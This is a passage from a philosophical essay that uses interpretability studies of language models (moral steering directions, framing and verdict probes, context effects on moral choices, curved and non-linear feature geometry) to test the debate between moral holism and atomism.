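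In preliminary steering tests, adding a concern's direction shifted the model's continuations towards that concern, and adding it more strongly had a larger effect. The tests included no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to know how much of the effect was specific to the concern.

If these are contributory directions at all, they are coarse. They indicate that care or loyalty is at issue, but no one has shown that they distinguish acts that honour that concern from acts that violate it.

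### One direction for cruelty, bad manners and poor harvests

To find out whether moral verdicts have their own direction, researchers have to compare them with other kinds of verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) makes this comparison in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the prompt's call for a judgment by some norm, or simply to the word "morally".

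They separated these possibilities with pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), one version better than the other:

| What the difference concerns | Example (better / worse) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
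| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| No one's conduct | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators, who did not know what the study was about, rated 242 candidate pairs, and 227 passed. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference within a pair was moral, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence averaged 0.2. Liga and colleagues call these last four groups the normative pairs, and they call the pairs that don't concern anyone's conduct the descriptive pairs.

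Each phrase's score is the model's total probability for 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", minus its total for 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". The gap is the difference in score between the two versions of a pair, and it measures how much more probability the model shifts toward approving words for the better version. Each phrase appeared once followed by "is morally" and once by "is", both times after two short sentences that set up a good-or-bad answer.

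They looked first at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much the answer changed. A head's share is its effect divided by the total for all heads. In a model with only three heads, effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

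In each model, the researchers had already used a separate set of moral pairs to select the ten heads that looked most specifically moral. If those heads specialized in moral judgment, their combined share should be larger on moral pairs than on normative pairs about things like tents and hedges. It was no larger. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the moral share to the normative share was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

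The models also relied on these heads for both moral and normative pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling the heads removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs. In 400 sentences such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms" from ETHICS, an existing collection, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts. Disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

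The researchers added pairs in which nobody's conduct is in question and something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. The heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about conduct when the prompt left out "morally". When the prompt included the word, their share was about halfway between their shares for conduct and for things like harvests.

Liga and colleagues then built a direction from the hidden states three quarters of the way through each model, by subtracting the average for the worse versions of the normative pairs from the average for the better versions. Both versions of a pair have the same subject, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of topic. They added this direction while the model read phrases that were not used to build it. The scores of both versions rose, by between 40 and 240% of the usual gap. This happened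 in all 14 models for moral, normative and descriptive pairs, with and without "morally", so a direction built from pairs about tents, party hosts, hedges and statistics could raise a model's score for mocking a child.

A direction built from the moral pairs alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with the normative direction, an angle of about 20 to 44 degrees. This is a strong resemblance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The two directions still differ enough that part of the moral one could be specific to moral judgments.

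Some of the agreement comes from how the study measures judgment. It scores every pair with the same 28 words, so anything that raises "good" and "right" and lowers "bad" and "wrong" will affect all kinds of pairs. A model's last layer guarantees that some such direction exists, but not that it appears this early or carries over from one kind of judgment to another. When models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a sentence with an evaluative word, however, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models. The phrases were also short, and the models were small by current standards.

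### The weaker signal for morality

The models could still tell moral matters from other kinds. Liga and colleagues added "is a matter of" to each phrase and had the models complete it. The word each model ranked highest among those for the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the direction associated with moral words from the eight smallest models shrank the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. In seven of the eight, this gap shrank more than the gap on other pairs.

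This signal reflects more than vocabulary. The researchers wrote 23 pairs of near-identical cases, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the case that affects someone else 90% of the time. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models' judgments were also stronger for harm to others than for the same harm to oneself, and they were never weaker.

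However, information about the category did not work like a verdict. Liga and colleagues made another direction by subtracting the average for the normative phrases from the average for the moral ones. Adding it made models more likely to call something a moral matter when asked, as expected of a topic direction, but it also lowered their evaluations of everything, including harvests.

Researchers searched sparse autoencoders for features that respond more to moral prompts than to neutral ones and found dozens in each. Most were detectors for the word "morally". A phrase about a harvest that ended in "is morally" activated these features 70 to 99% as much as a moral phrase did, while a moral phrase without the word hardly activated them. A researcher who tested only moral prompts containing the word could easily have mistaken these detectors for moral features.

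### Rules, consequences and verdicts

A verdict direction should also give the same reading however the question is framed. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi took scenarios from three existing collections and asked about them with either a rule framing ("Given the social rule that...") or a consequence framing, which told the model to consider the effects on those involved. Within each framing, half of the acts were labeled acceptable in the collections and half unacceptable, so that a probe for the framing would not simply pick up acceptability, or vice versa.

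Shi fitted one probe for the framing and one for the verdict. In every model, the framing probe's readings correlated with the framing at 0.87 or higher and hardly at all with the verdict, and the verdict probe showed the reverse pattern. The correlation between the two probes' readings was below 0.04 in every model. So a single direction separated acceptable from unacceptable acts under both framings.

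Shi writes that a model with a framing direction "has distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". On 32 newly written items, the framing probe was right 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search.

The verdict probe also deserves some suspicion. It matched the labels perfectly on held-out items from the same collections, but only one model's answers were checked, and they matched the labels only 61% of the time. The model may contain information that it doesn't use when it answers, or the probe may have picked up a difference in how the collections word acceptable and unacceptable acts.

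When Shi steered the model by adding the verdict direction, the odds that it would call an acceptable act "acceptable" roughly tripled under the rule framing but fell by about a third under the consequence framing. If this holds up, a vector that tracks the verdict under both framings shifts it in opposite directions. The decrease is small and only just statistically significant. It may also arise because Shi built the vector from a probe's weights, which Yao and colleagues warn against using to displace a hidden state. Liga and colleagues used a difference of means and found that it shifted every kind of judgment the same way.

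Shi also wrote ten conflict cases, in which the two framings call for opposite answers. In one, a doctor has one dose of a drug that both a child and a 70-year-old need, and the 70-year-old was first on the waiting list. Giving the dose to the older patient is acceptable if the model has to follow the rule of first come, first served, but not if the question stresses the about 60 extra years of life the child would gain. Adding the framing direction raised the model's accuracy from 4 to 7 out of 10 on the rule-framed questions and left it at 8 out of 10 on the consequence-framed ones.

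Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" could not produce this difference. But the push also made "acceptable" more likely in the consequence-framed cases, and Shi suggests those answers stayed the same because the model was already confident about them. If so, a general push might explain both results. Ten cases is also a very small sample, and the paper gives two figures with opposite signs, +2.0 and −1.1, for what appears to be the same effect of steering on acceptable acts under the rule framing. Removing either direction made hardly any selective difference to the judgments, so the model does not seem to depend on them. The readings are decent evidence that framing and verdict are separate in these models, but the conflict cases add little to that evidence.

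### Would harvests need principles too?

On the evidence so far, the direction closest to a verdict direction tracks whether something is good or bad in a broad sense. Cruelty is bad in this sense, but so is losing a raffle, which isn't morally wrong. A researcher who wanted specifically moral verdicts would have to combine this direction with some measure of whether the matter is a moral one.

This weakens the charge of generalism. If relying on a direction for wrongness committed someone to moral principles, relying on the shared direction would also commit them to principles about what makes hedges, camping trips and harvests good. Few people would think that averaging hidden states commits them to such principles.

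A defender of the charge could accept this consequence. Holism was never only about morality, and Schroeder's example of the library thief concerns reasons for belief. So users of the shared direction may be committed to atomism about everything that can make something good or bad. But atomism this broad is clearly false of harvests. Steady rain is good for a growing crop, and the same rain in the week before reaping can ruin it. A model can place both harvests correctly on one line from good to bad, and readers of its score need not believe that rain always counts in a harvest's favour. It is hard to see why their commitments would change if the model scored lies instead of harvests.

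The shared direction doesn't support particularism either. There may well be a tidy rule about rain and crops, as there is about compost, and a model may have learned it. Liga and colleagues say they cannot yet tell what the heads they found compute, so the heads might add up fixed contributions or do something far more sensitive to context.

A generalist would do better to look at the directions for single concerns, such as care or loyalty, because atomism is about how each consideration counts. So far, these directions show that models detect when such a concern is at issue. None of the five studies held one concern fixed, varied the circumstances, and checked whether it ever switched from counting against an act to counting for it.

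## Whether considerations change polarity with context

Some of the philosophical examples in which a consideration seems to change sides don't show a full reversal. In Levine's example, a borrowed item turns out to be stolen. According to a lecture handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), where the item is a library book, Dancy claims only that the loan no longer gives you any reason to return it to the person who lent it. The theft removes that reason without turning the loan into a reason against returning the book. You do have a reason not to give the book to the thief, but you would have an equally strong one if you had found the book on a bus.

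The handout lists six of Dancy's favourite examples, and three of them work like this. In another of the three, Satan feels pain whenever anyone acts rightly, but his pain is no reason against doing so.

Telling a Gestapo agent the correct time is a better candidate for a reversal. On the holist reading, the truth of an answer counts in favour of giving it to a stranger at a bus stop and against giving it to the agent. But a true answer is also useful. Suppose the agent has just checked his watch and is only making conversation, so the answer is of no use to him. If a true answer still seems worse than a false one, its truth counts against giving it. If not, the objection was to helping him. The true answer seems much less regrettable in this version, which suggests that the help mattered more than the truth.

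### Outweighed, or part of a larger reason

An atomist can reply that the original reason still applies but another reason outweighs it. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, gives the example of stealing someone's change because there is no other way to call an ambulance. The theft is right, but he thinks stealing still counts against it. Similarly, the loan might still count in favour of returning the book to the thief, and honesty in favour of giving the agent the right time.

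When a reason is outweighed, you usually still owe something to the person you let down, as Ross observed of broken promises. But it is hard to believe that you owe the thief an apology for taking the book to the library instead, or the agent one for telling him the wrong time. So the reply that the original reason is merely outweighed is less convincing here than in the ambulance case.

The other atomist reply is that the original description left out part of the reason. Perhaps the full reason to return a book is that you borrowed it from someone *who rightfully owns it*. That reason is absent when the lender is a thief, so it hasn't changed polarity. In the Gestapo case, the full reason might be that the answer is true and the person asking will not use it to do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Roger Crisp, Hooker and Joseph Raz among those who appeal to "whole" reasons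 in this way.

Hooker uses both replies, depending on the case. He thinks a coerced promise has no moral force, so he writes the conditions into the reason. In his version, it always counts in an act's favour that it keeps a morally permissible promise that nobody obtained by coercion or deception. For harm, he leaves both options open. Harming people might always count against an act, even as part of a just punishment, or the principle against harm might make exceptions for punishment, protecting the innocent, respecting people's informed wishes and fair competition.

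Atomists can also limit their claim to some reasons. Tsu (2018) writes in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* that Hooker, Crisp, and McNaughton and Rawling all accept holism about non-moral considerations, but think that considerations described in terms of virtues keep their polarity. Dancy makes no exception for virtues. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he suggests that wiping a torturer's brow might be considerate but that this is no reason to do it, which is another case of disabling.

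### Do whole reasons recur?

Raz (2000) argues in *The truth in particularism* that something must explain why one action is good and another is bad. If returning one borrowed book is right and returning another is wrong, the two cases must differ in some other way. Dancy agrees, but he says that the explanation can be a missing enabler, and that adding enablers to the reason produces only a "guarantee" that the combination contains a reason.

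This doesn't refute the atomist, who never accepted the distinction between reasons and enablers. Dancy also argues that the list of conditions will keep growing until it includes almost every non-moral fact about the act, making it useless to anyone deciding what to do. The handout answers that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his examples.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. W. Price worries that such large reasons would seldom recur, and that people might then not count as acting for reasons at all. How serious this is depends on how many conditions a reason includes. Most people who lend books own them, so a whole reason that mentions ownership recurs constantly, but one that listed forty conditions might never recur. Also, somebody returning a book normally thinks about the loan, not about who legally owns the book. But Raz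 distinguishes between the evaluative and guiding functions of reasons, so he could say that the loan guides the borrower even though the whole reason makes the act right.

Price also sees why Dancy has to keep the conditions out of the reason. According to Hooker's *Introduction* (2013) to a collection of essays on Dancy's work, Price points out that if the conditions were part of the reason's content, it would be "less plausible" that new information could always cancel or reverse the reason. Much of the dispute over holism therefore depends on which facts are part of a reason and which are background. We can't settle that from verdicts alone, whether they come from people or a model.

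### A test with four cases

Verdicts can settle the narrower question of whether one clearly described feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. But a changed verdict is not enough to show this. In *Problems for hard moral particularism*, Cecchini (2020) imagines that you have promised to pick up a friend and then discover that he is plotting a terrorist attack on a mall. Clearly you should no longer pick him up, whether your reason to keep the promise has disappeared or the duty to save lives overrides it.

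The missing information is what the verdict would have been *without* the promise. To find out, a researcher can use what psychologists call a factorial design, which varies two things independently and includes every combination. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the judgment of an act, with higher numbers more favourable. Let *a* be 1 if the feature of interest is present and 0 if not, and let *b* be 1 if the unusual circumstance holds and 0 if not. The feature then has two effects to compare:

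in the usual circumstance: *s*(1, 0) − *s*(0, 0)

in the unusual circumstance: *s*(1, 1) − *s*(0, 1)

If the effects are equal, the feature has the same weight in both circumstances. If they differ in size, the feature and the circumstance interact. If they have opposite signs, the feature has changed polarity.

For the book, the act is handing it to a person who asks for it. Let *a* be 1 if you borrowed the book from that person and 0 if you found it on a bus. Let *b* be 1 if that person stole it and 0 if that person owns it. The numbers in this table are invented:

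| What the theft does to the loan | *s*(0, 0): found, owner asks | *s*(1, 0): borrowed, owner asks | Effect of the loan | *s*(0, 1): found, thief asks | *s*(1, 1): borrowed, thief asks | Effect of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighs it | 2 | 6 | +4 | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Weakens it | 2 | 6 | +4 | −6 | −5 | +1 |
| Disables it | 2 | 6 | +4 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Reverses it | 2 | 6 | +4 | −6 | −8 | −2 |

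A researcher who asked only about the borrowed book would see the judgment go from positive to negative in every row, so the cases about the found book are needed to tell the rows apart. The third row is Dancy's view of the example. Someone who put the example in the fourth row would have to think it worse to give the thief a book he lent you than a book you found.

A difference in the size of a feature's effect is weaker evidence than a difference in its sign, because size depends on the scale of measurement. Statisticians often model choices in log odds. Suppose a feature always adds 1 to the log odds of a "yes". It raises a probability of 50% by 23 percentage points, but a probability of 95% by only 3. So an effect that is constant on one scale can seem to vary with context on another. A difference in sign doesn't have this problem, because converting scores to another scale preserves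 their order. It is harder to show that a context disables a feature, since an effect of zero is difficult to distinguish from a small one.

Dancy's friendship example is a reason not to treat this test as a definition of polarity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also considers the suggestion that a feature matters if it would decide the issue when no other feature was relevant. He compares this to working out a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining a match with no other players on the field. The four-case test is less extreme because it removes only one feature and keeps the rest. But removing one feature can change how the others count, just as the other players might play differently if one left the field. The test still provides good evidence about polarity.

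### When both sides can claim the same numbers

Even a clear reversal would leave an atomist with something to say. Dancy asks what happens if you have promised not to keep your next three promises. Suppose that you then promise to meet a friend. Let *a* be 1 if you promised to meet her and *b* be 1 if you made the strange earlier promise. With invented weights, the case for meeting her might be

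*s* = 5*a* − 6*ab*

The promise to your friend raises the score by 5 if you never made the earlier promise, but lowers it by 1 if you did.

An atomist can reply that the promise to meet her still adds 5. Meeting her would now also break the earlier promise, which takes away 6. A holist can write the same formula as

*s* = (5 − 6*b*) *a*

and say that the weight of the promise has gone from 5 to −1. The two formulas are equal for all values of *a* and *b*, so no experiment that measures only *s* can choose between them.

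A review of one of Dancy's books in the TLS, a literary weekly, makes a similar point about punishment. When a murderer suffers in prison, one could say that the value of the punishment outweighs the badness of the pain, or that the murder makes the pain good instead of bad. The reviewer begins to hope for a "translation theorem" between atomism and holism, which would leave the two sides to argue about which description is more natural.

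They may have a little more to argue about than that. The atomist's reading is attractive here because *ab* stands for breaking a promise, which counts against acts in many other cases too. It would be much less attractive if *ab* stood only for "true, and said to a Gestapo agent". An atomist needs to find a reason, such as not helping the Gestapo, that also counts in cases that don't involve telling the truth.

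A language model might provide extra evidence, because researchers can examine its internal workings as well as its verdict. They could check whether the model's reading for promise-breaking rises when meeting the friend would break the earlier promise. If that reading rose, and the promise to the friend separately raised the verdict by its usual amount, the atomist's description would fit the model's workings. If the model instead stopped using the promise to the friend, or used it with the opposite sign, the holist's description would fit better.

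### How much context moves models and people

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran one of the larger experiments on how context affects models. From an existing collection of dilemmas, they kept those where annotators had agreed that exactly one option broke a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". They then used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma and reviewed the results by hand. This left 302 base scenarios, 108 of which had all three variations.

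In one base scenario, a criminal gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variation adds the hostages' terrified screams. In the relational variation, the hostages are your family. In every version, the options are to kill the leader or to refuse.

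The researchers tested 22 models on the scenarios. Each model answered each version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 usually preferred to follow the rule. When the researchers added context, nearly all of them shifted towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variations had the largest effect on average. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for two of them usually made little difference.

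Models that rarely broke rules in the base scenarios shifted about as much as models that often did. This result compares the averages of different models, so it doesn't show that context adds a fixed amount, or that killing, for example, has the same weight in different contexts within one model.

The effect of context did vary with the rule. Spelling out good consequences made models about 14 points more likely to disable someone, 6 points more likely to deceive and less than half a point more likely to cheat. This could be a sign of interaction, but the scenarios about disabling people differ from those about cheating, and the consequences may be more serious in some scenarios than in others.

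Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. They showed each person only one version of a scenario and asked them to follow their first intuition. The share who chose to break the rule rose by 12.2 percentage points in the relational variations, 10.5 in the emotional ones and 8.3 in the consequentialist ones. So people responded most to family ties, while most of the models responded most to stated consequences. The respondents were mainly young Europeans, and the researchers suggest that people asked for a gut reaction may think less about consequences.

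A model that agreed with people about the base scenarios did not necessarily respond to context as they did. GPT-4o Mini had the highest agreement on the base scenarios, at 65%. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts in the emotional variations matched people's more closely than any other model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.61. However, a few high correlations would probably arise by chance among the 66 calculated, each from at most 20 scenarios. People and models differed more clearly when a scenario included an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger. In those scenarios, all three kinds of context shifted people's judgments a lot and models' judgments hardly at all.

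### Why these shifts fit both views

These results show that context affects models' moral choices, which atomists and holists both expect, but not whether context changed how much the broken rule counted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives rescuing the hostages a weight of 6 and killing the leader a weight of −7. The total is −1, so it refuses to kill. When the hostages become family, the total rises to +1. This could be because the rescue now weighs 8 or because killing now weighs only −5, and the model's choice would be the same either way.

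To find out, researchers would need two more versions of the story, in which someone can rescue the hostages without killing anyone. The effect of killing is the score for the violent rescue minus the score for the peaceful one:

| Explanation | Strangers, peaceful | Strangers, violent | Effect of killing | Family, peaceful | Family, violent | Effect of killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rescue matters more | 6 | −1 | −7 | 8 | 1 | −7 |
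| Killing matters less | 6 | −1 | −7 | 6 | 1 | −5 |

Neither row shows a change of polarity. Killing would change polarity only if the model preferred the violent rescue to the peaceful one when the hostages are family. Few holists would want to defend that preference, so killing is a poor candidate for a reversal, and jokes and true answers are more promising.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their experiment cannot detect interactions between competing moral factors, because they changed one thing at a time. They also had no control for irrelevant changes, so even a remark about the weather might have changed the models' responses slightly.

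Liga and colleagues' seatbelt cases come closer to the four-case test, but the models' judgments changed in strength, not in sign.

Research on exceptions to rules faces the same ambiguity. Sauter and Schirmer cite *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin et al., 2022) as finding that models failed to apply rules flexibly in new contexts. The models it tested were far weaker than today's. But even if a current model made every exception correctly, its verdicts alone would not show whether the reason behind the rule no longer applied or still applied but was outweighed.

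### Turning sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control how much context affected one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each kind of context, they subtracted the model's hidden state at the end of the base scenario from its hidden state at the end of the altered scenario. They then averaged these differences across scenarios, weighting each in proportion to how much the context had raised the model's probability of breaking the rule. Scenarios where the probability had not risen got zero weight.

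They added the resulting vector, multiplied by a strength between −5 and 5, to the model's hidden states and rescaled these to their original length. On 32 scenarios not used to build the vectors, positive strengths increased the shift towards breaking the rule and negative strengths reduced it. Steering worked for all three kinds of context but lowered the model's scores by 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics. Written instructions to ignore the context reduced the shift more than steering did, but only for the consequentialist variations.

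Sauter and Schirmer describe this as controlling the model's sensitivity to context. However, at the strongest negative setting the average shift went past zero, so the steered model was less willing to break the rule with the added context than the ordinary model was without it. If steering only changed how strongly the model responded to context, the shift should have stopped at zero. A general push towards following rules could easily take it further. Such a push is plausible because, when building the vectors, they gave the most weight to scenarios where the model had become more willing to break a rule. They also describe adding the vector to a base scenario as a way to simulate the context, which assumes that the vector has an effect even when the context is absent.

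In their main test, the researchers steered only the altered scenarios. If they also steered the base scenarios by the same amount, a general push would move both versions and leave the difference between them roughly the same, while a real change in sensitivity would widen or narrow it.

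## Whether model features are single, straight and stable across contexts

A researcher could run the four-case test on a model's hidden states instead of its answers, but the result would mean little unless the verdict direction measured the same thing in all four cases. The charge of generalism relies on a similar assumption, that one fixed vector measures wrongness in every text. This assumption would fail if a feature took up more than one dimension, lay along several directions at once, or moved to the other end of its direction when the context changed. Such a reversal looks a lot like holism, though the resemblance may be misleading.

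### Weekdays in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported the circular arrangement of weekdays in language models. Since any two unrelated features can be plotted on a plane, the paper first defines when a feature needs two dimensions. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A place's location reduces to two features because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. A circle isn't reducible, because however you turn the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical ones.

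Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the features that pointed in similar directions, and checked the shape each group traced out. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, and all three ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 groups on their measure of irreducibility.

If Monday is day 0, an idealised version of the weekday circle puts day *k* at

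(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

On this circle, no fixed vector represents "one day later". Going from Monday to Tuesday moves the point by (−0.38, 0.78), and going from Thursday to Friday moves it by (0, −0.87). A fixed direction is still enough to answer a yes-or-no question about the day. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest, so a cut-off at 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. A linear probe for "it is Monday" would be perfectly accurate without revealing that the days form a circle.

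To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and both did much better on similar problems about months. The researchers then changed the hidden state's position on the circle to that of a different day, set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the problems, and checked whether the model favoured the answer for the new day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a model can represent the days in a circle without being able to use it to solve these problems.

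### Shape and use

Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early" moved a day's point slightly towards the day before, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the points by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours. The paper concludes that the model represents the days as seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle.

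Other concepts may be continuous. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) describes curved arrangements, or manifolds, for colours, years and dates. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), such curves are everywhere in language models, and steering along those for colour and temperature changes the output smoothly. But Gupta and colleagues found that steering can look smooth near a model's output and step-like when it starts in an early layer. So if researchers found wrongs arranged along a curve from trivial to grave, they would need further tests to show that the points in between represented moderately serious wrongs.

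The shape of a feature also doesn't reveal how a model calculates with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't go halfway round a circle, as a circular arrangement of months might suggest. When they copied part of the hidden state from the problem "6+8=" into a problem about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from months into ordinary addition, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time (counting answers that were 100 too high) and never named a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer that also add weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

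This is compatible with the experiments on the circle, which showed that it carries information about the day or month in the problem. The model can take that information from the circle and then do ordinary arithmetic with it. Similarly, a straight direction for deception would show where the model stores the information that an act is deceptive, but not how the model uses that information.

### Codes that use size instead of direction

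A circle is still linear in a loose sense, because it lies in a flat plane. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that isn't linear even in that sense. They trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a single running memory, to repeat up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. A linear code would give each position its own part of the memory. The smallest networks instead gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred, and used the amount of that direction to show its position.

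A simplified version of the code might store the sequence A, B, A as

1 × **a** + 0.1 × **b** + 0.01 × **a** = 1.01**a** + 0.1**b**

where **a** and **b** are the directions for the two symbols. To read it, the network finds the largest component, outputs A, subtracts 1 × **a**, and is left with 0.1**b** + 0.01**a**. Now **b** is the largest, and so on. The researchers call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. No fixed direction gives the third symbol, because every direction cuts through all the layers.

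They tested this by trying to change one symbol in the memory without disturbing the others. In networks with 64 memory units, edits that assumed a separate linear part for each symbol never worked, and edits that assumed one for each pair of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time. Edits that adjusted the right direction by the right amount worked 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 units, the linear edits worked every time. Only the small networks relied on the onion code alone, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They suspect that large language models could also be pushed to store information this way, since these models must fit a huge number of features into a limited space. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear code for a variable that affects its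 output.

If a model stored moral features in layers, a linear probe for deception could fail badly. That failure would result from how the model stores the features, and it would not show that deception counts in favor of an act in one case and against it in another.

### What a curved moral feature would mean

A curved moral feature might seem to help the holist, because moving along a curve can raise a reading at first and then lower it. Consider how severe a punishment is, on a scale from 0 to 10, for an offence that deserves about a 5. Suppose that a model represents severity *x* along an arc, as the pair (*x*, *x*²), and that the verdict direction is (10, −1). The reading is then

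10*x* − *x*²

which is 16 at a severity of 2, 25 at 5 and 16 again at 8. Extra severity counts in favour of a lenient sentence and against a harsh one, although the direction never changes.

A holist could call this a change of polarity. An atomist could reply that the reason was always the punishment's fit with the offence, not its severity, and that a better fit always counts in favour. The arc doesn't settle this dispute, which is the same one as before. The model could also have stored severity along a straight line and computed the squared term in a later layer. The verdicts would then be identical, and both philosophers could make the same arguments they made about the arc.

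We can just as easily imagine a curved feature paired with a constant reason. Suppose you promised to return a book on Thursday. A model may well represent Thursday as a point on a circle, but the promise would favour returning the book on the promised day in the same way if that day were Tuesday, which is the constancy that atomists attribute to reasons.

A property can also have several directions. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found that up to five orthogonal directions carry truth in Gemma-2-9B, and that the usual difference-of-means vector overlaps only with the first, and only slightly. If wrongness were like this, a researcher with one direction would be measuring only part of it. This would not settle whether a consideration such as deception changes polarity across contexts, because the reading along each direction could respond to deception either consistently or variably.

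### Shifts that leave comparisons intact

Context can shift a model's hidden states even when a feature keeps its shape. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of short web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and found that the hidden states for any one day were widely scattered. Their typical distance from the day's average position was 0.65 times the radius of the circle, not much less than the gap between neighbouring days. The researchers then swapped the final weekday in each excerpt for each of the other six and subtracted the average hidden state of the seven versions from each. This reduced the typical distance to 0.23 times the radius, and the hidden states formed seven neat clusters.

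So most of the effect of context was to push all seven days the same way. Roughly,

*h* = *c* + *v*

where *c* depends only on the preceding text and *v* only on the day. The reading along any direction *w* is then *w* · *c* + *w* · *v*. Context changes its level, but the difference between two days in the same context stays the same because *w* · *c* cancels.

Such a shift may explain why the probes for moral concerns still ranked matched pairs correctly on dilemmas even though their cut-offs failed. If context only shifts readings, a researcher can still run the four-case test, because it relies on differences between matched texts. The wrongness score of a single text would be much less trustworthy.

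### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In some conversations the differences themselves change sign. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and fitted a linear probe to tell the factual answers from the non-factual ones. They fitted a second probe in the same way to questions about ethics. To summarise the results they used a margin, which adds up, over all the questions,

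score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative total means the probe scores wrong answers higher than right ones on average.

The first test was a short conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and gives a couple of examples, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The probes separated right from wrong answers cleanly before this conversation, but by the end the margins for both factuality and ethics were negative. The same reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly. Gemma's own accuracy in answering general factual questions also fell, from 99% to 12%.

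Lampinen and colleagues point out that these probes may always have measured something like "this is the answer that the situation calls for", rather than factuality or ethics. The models are trained to give factual and ethical answers, so a probe fitted to ordinary questions could pick up either property. On opposite day, the situation calls for the false answer. If this is right, the direction kept its meaning throughout, and the researchers mislabelled it.

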